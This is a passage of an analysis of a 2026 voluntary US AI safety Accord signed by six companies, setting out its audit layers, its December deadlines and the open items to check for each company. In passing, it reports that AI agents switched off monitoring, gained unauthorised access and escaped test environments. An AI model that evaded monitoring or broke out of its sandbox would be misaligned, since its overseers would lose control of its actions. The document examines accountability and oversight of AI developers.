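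Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so she has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need qualified auditors. An accreditation rule could also favour firms like hers over research nonprofits such as METR. But anyone can confirm her main point by reading the Accord, which contains no such definitions. She also concedes that people with an assurance background aren't automatically qualified to judge how a model behaves, and that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers.

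Some of her proposals deserve more trust than others. Auditors would disclose their business ties to the developer, explain their methods and state what they left out. These rules would constrain Schellman as much as its competitors. Her suggestion of accreditation "where appropriate" needs more caution because it could limit competition. It also conflicts with Cato's view that freedom from licensing is one of the Accord's strengths. The disclosure rules don't conflict with that view, since a company could still hire any auditor it liked and publish its other dealings with that auditor.

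Breaking the Accord carries no set penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and a president can hurt a company in ways that no pledge lists. Cato mentions export controls as one possible way. The threat may worry the signatories, but it depends more on the president's mood than on their compliance, so it is a poor substitute for a known fine.

### Who checks

Each company appoints or hires everyone who does the checking under the Accord. The internal team answers to management, the company chooses the auditor, and both report to a committee of the company's board. Kumari notes that the government appoints no common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. This could still work well in a company whose directors want to hear bad news, but outsiders would have trouble telling which companies are like that, because the reports need not go further than the board.

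The government has at least set up a body that can ask questions. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the administration's AI task force had formally adopted its charter. On the day of the signing, Trump also spoke about a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name any members or explain what it would do.

### What changed after the signing

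On 3 December 2026, members of the task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the terms given in a White House statement, which lists SpaceX where the Accord lists xAI.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do | Where the wording stays soft |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Nothing on the team's powers |
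| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | No test of independence and no duty to publish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process to implement internal controls | They need only announce a process, although the Accord itself requires the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Unclear whether all six share one minimum or each sets its own |
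| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | A company that tries and fails has kept its word |

The dates make the Accord much easier to judge. In September a company without an auditor could say it was still looking, and it could have given the same answer for years, but any company still without one on 1 January 2027 will have missed a deadline. The government never added dates like these to the White House commitments of 2023, even when it revised them. The Accord's dates came nine weeks after the signing and support the defenders' claim that it was a beginning. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement".

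The new wording is stronger in one respect, because it gives the board committee the specific task of reviewing the company's compliance with the Accord. In September the committee was only to oversee the controls and receive reports. But "will aim to" resembles the phrase that let NATO members miss their spending target for years after 2014. NATO published every member's spending figure, whereas the White House statement, as CNA reports it, doesn't commit anyone to publish which boards have met.

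Another change may weaken the hacking clause. The September text refers to models that access systems in "unintended" ways, while the December statement uses "unexpected" instead. A company that knew its agents tended to break out of their test environments could say that another escape was expected, even though it was unintended. The drafters probably didn't mean to create this loophole, and the original text still stands, but a company under pressure might quote the later version.

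There is still no penalty for missing a date, as Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The first deadline also leaves only four weeks to hire an auditor. Anthropic took nearly five weeks to go from promising outside access to reaching an agreement with METR, and OpenAI took about two months to announce its own programme. A company that began looking on 3 December would probably sign a narrow contract, unless it found a standard audit to buy.

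Part of the purpose was still to reassure the public. According to the same White House statement, the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This reassurance is unrelated to the four layers.

### Twenty-four items

Six companies and four layers make 24 items to check. In the table below, the first row describes the public evidence that would settle each column, and the other rows contain only documented facts or company-specific questions. "Open" means the item still needs checking, not that the company has failed, since the answer may already be on its website or in a filing to investors.

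| | Internal controls | Internal checking team | External auditor or evaluator | Independent board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What would settle it** | A published description of the controls, and prompt reports when a model gets past them | The team's leader, whom that person reports to, and whether the team can stop a release | The auditor's name, other business with the company, scope, and a summary of findings | Members' names and ties to the company, and the date of a meeting on the Accord |
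| Anthropic | Framework published; four cases of unauthorised access reported before the signing | Has risk teams; their power to stop a release is open | METR inside the company since October 2026, with no company veto on its findings | Open |
| Google | Framework published | Unclear which body can halt a release without executives' agreement | Open | Open |
| Meta | Framework published; testing incident disclosed before the signing | Open | Open | Open, including whether members can resist a controlling shareholder |
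| Nvidia | Framework published; open which of its models count as frontier | Open | Open | Open |
| OpenAI | Framework published; disclosed in October that agents had been able to switch off monitoring | Has a Safety Advisory Group, which its leaders can override | Four organisations announced in November, with narrow assignments | Safety committee since 2024; a meeting on the Accord is open |
| xAI | Framework published | Open | Open | Open, including whether xAI or SpaceX must provide the committee |

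The first column is the fullest, mainly because all six companies had published a safety framework by December 2025. California law has also required large developers to publish and follow one since January 2026. Much of the first layer is therefore nominal for these companies. The clause on hacking is the exception, and OpenAI's experience shows why a description of the controls isn't enough to determine whether a company has met it.

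Of the 24 items, Anthropic's external evaluator is the closest to being settled, because METR's job includes checking whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices. OpenAI's case is less clear. The third layer describes checking whether a company's safety controls as a whole work as intended, and none of OpenAI's four partners has that task.

Neither arrangement is good evidence that the Accord changed anything, because both companies had promised outside evaluators before the signing. The other four companies, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, are a better test. If they all name auditors in the last weeks of December, the deadline will probably have affected at least the timing, as the Seoul deadline did when five companies published their frameworks in the month it fell. Eastland gives Anthropic and OpenAI only as examples of firms that had already committed to evaluators, so it is still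 worth checking whether any of the other four had made plans before September.

### The verdict so far

On the day of the signing, the Accord was mainly symbolic. It had an election-season audience and no dates, and it left the companies to define almost every important word. The December meeting made it somewhat more substantive. Companies that had no outside auditor now have a new duty to hire one by a fixed date, and outsiders can check whether they have done so, at least if the companies name their auditors. Anthropic had already taken on more than this, so the third layer adds almost nothing to its obligations.

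The evidence doesn't yet support calling the Accord either substantive as a whole or empty. On 4 December every deadline was still ahead, and a company could meet them all by hiring a friendly auditor and keeping the report private. But the administration returned to the voluntary text after the election and made it more specific, which governments seldom do with declarations they no longer have a use for.

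Readers should be able to improve on this verdict by February 2027. The most persuasive good sign would be an auditor's published summary that contains something the company would rather have kept quiet, followed by a change to the controls or a delayed release. The auditors' names, disclosure of their business ties, and a list of the board committees that had met would be weaker but useful evidence. It would be a bad sign if the dates passed without anyone at the White House mentioning them, or if a company's auditor were the firm that had designed its controls. The verdict should also become less favorable if signatories cite the Accord as a reason to repeal state laws that already carry penalties.
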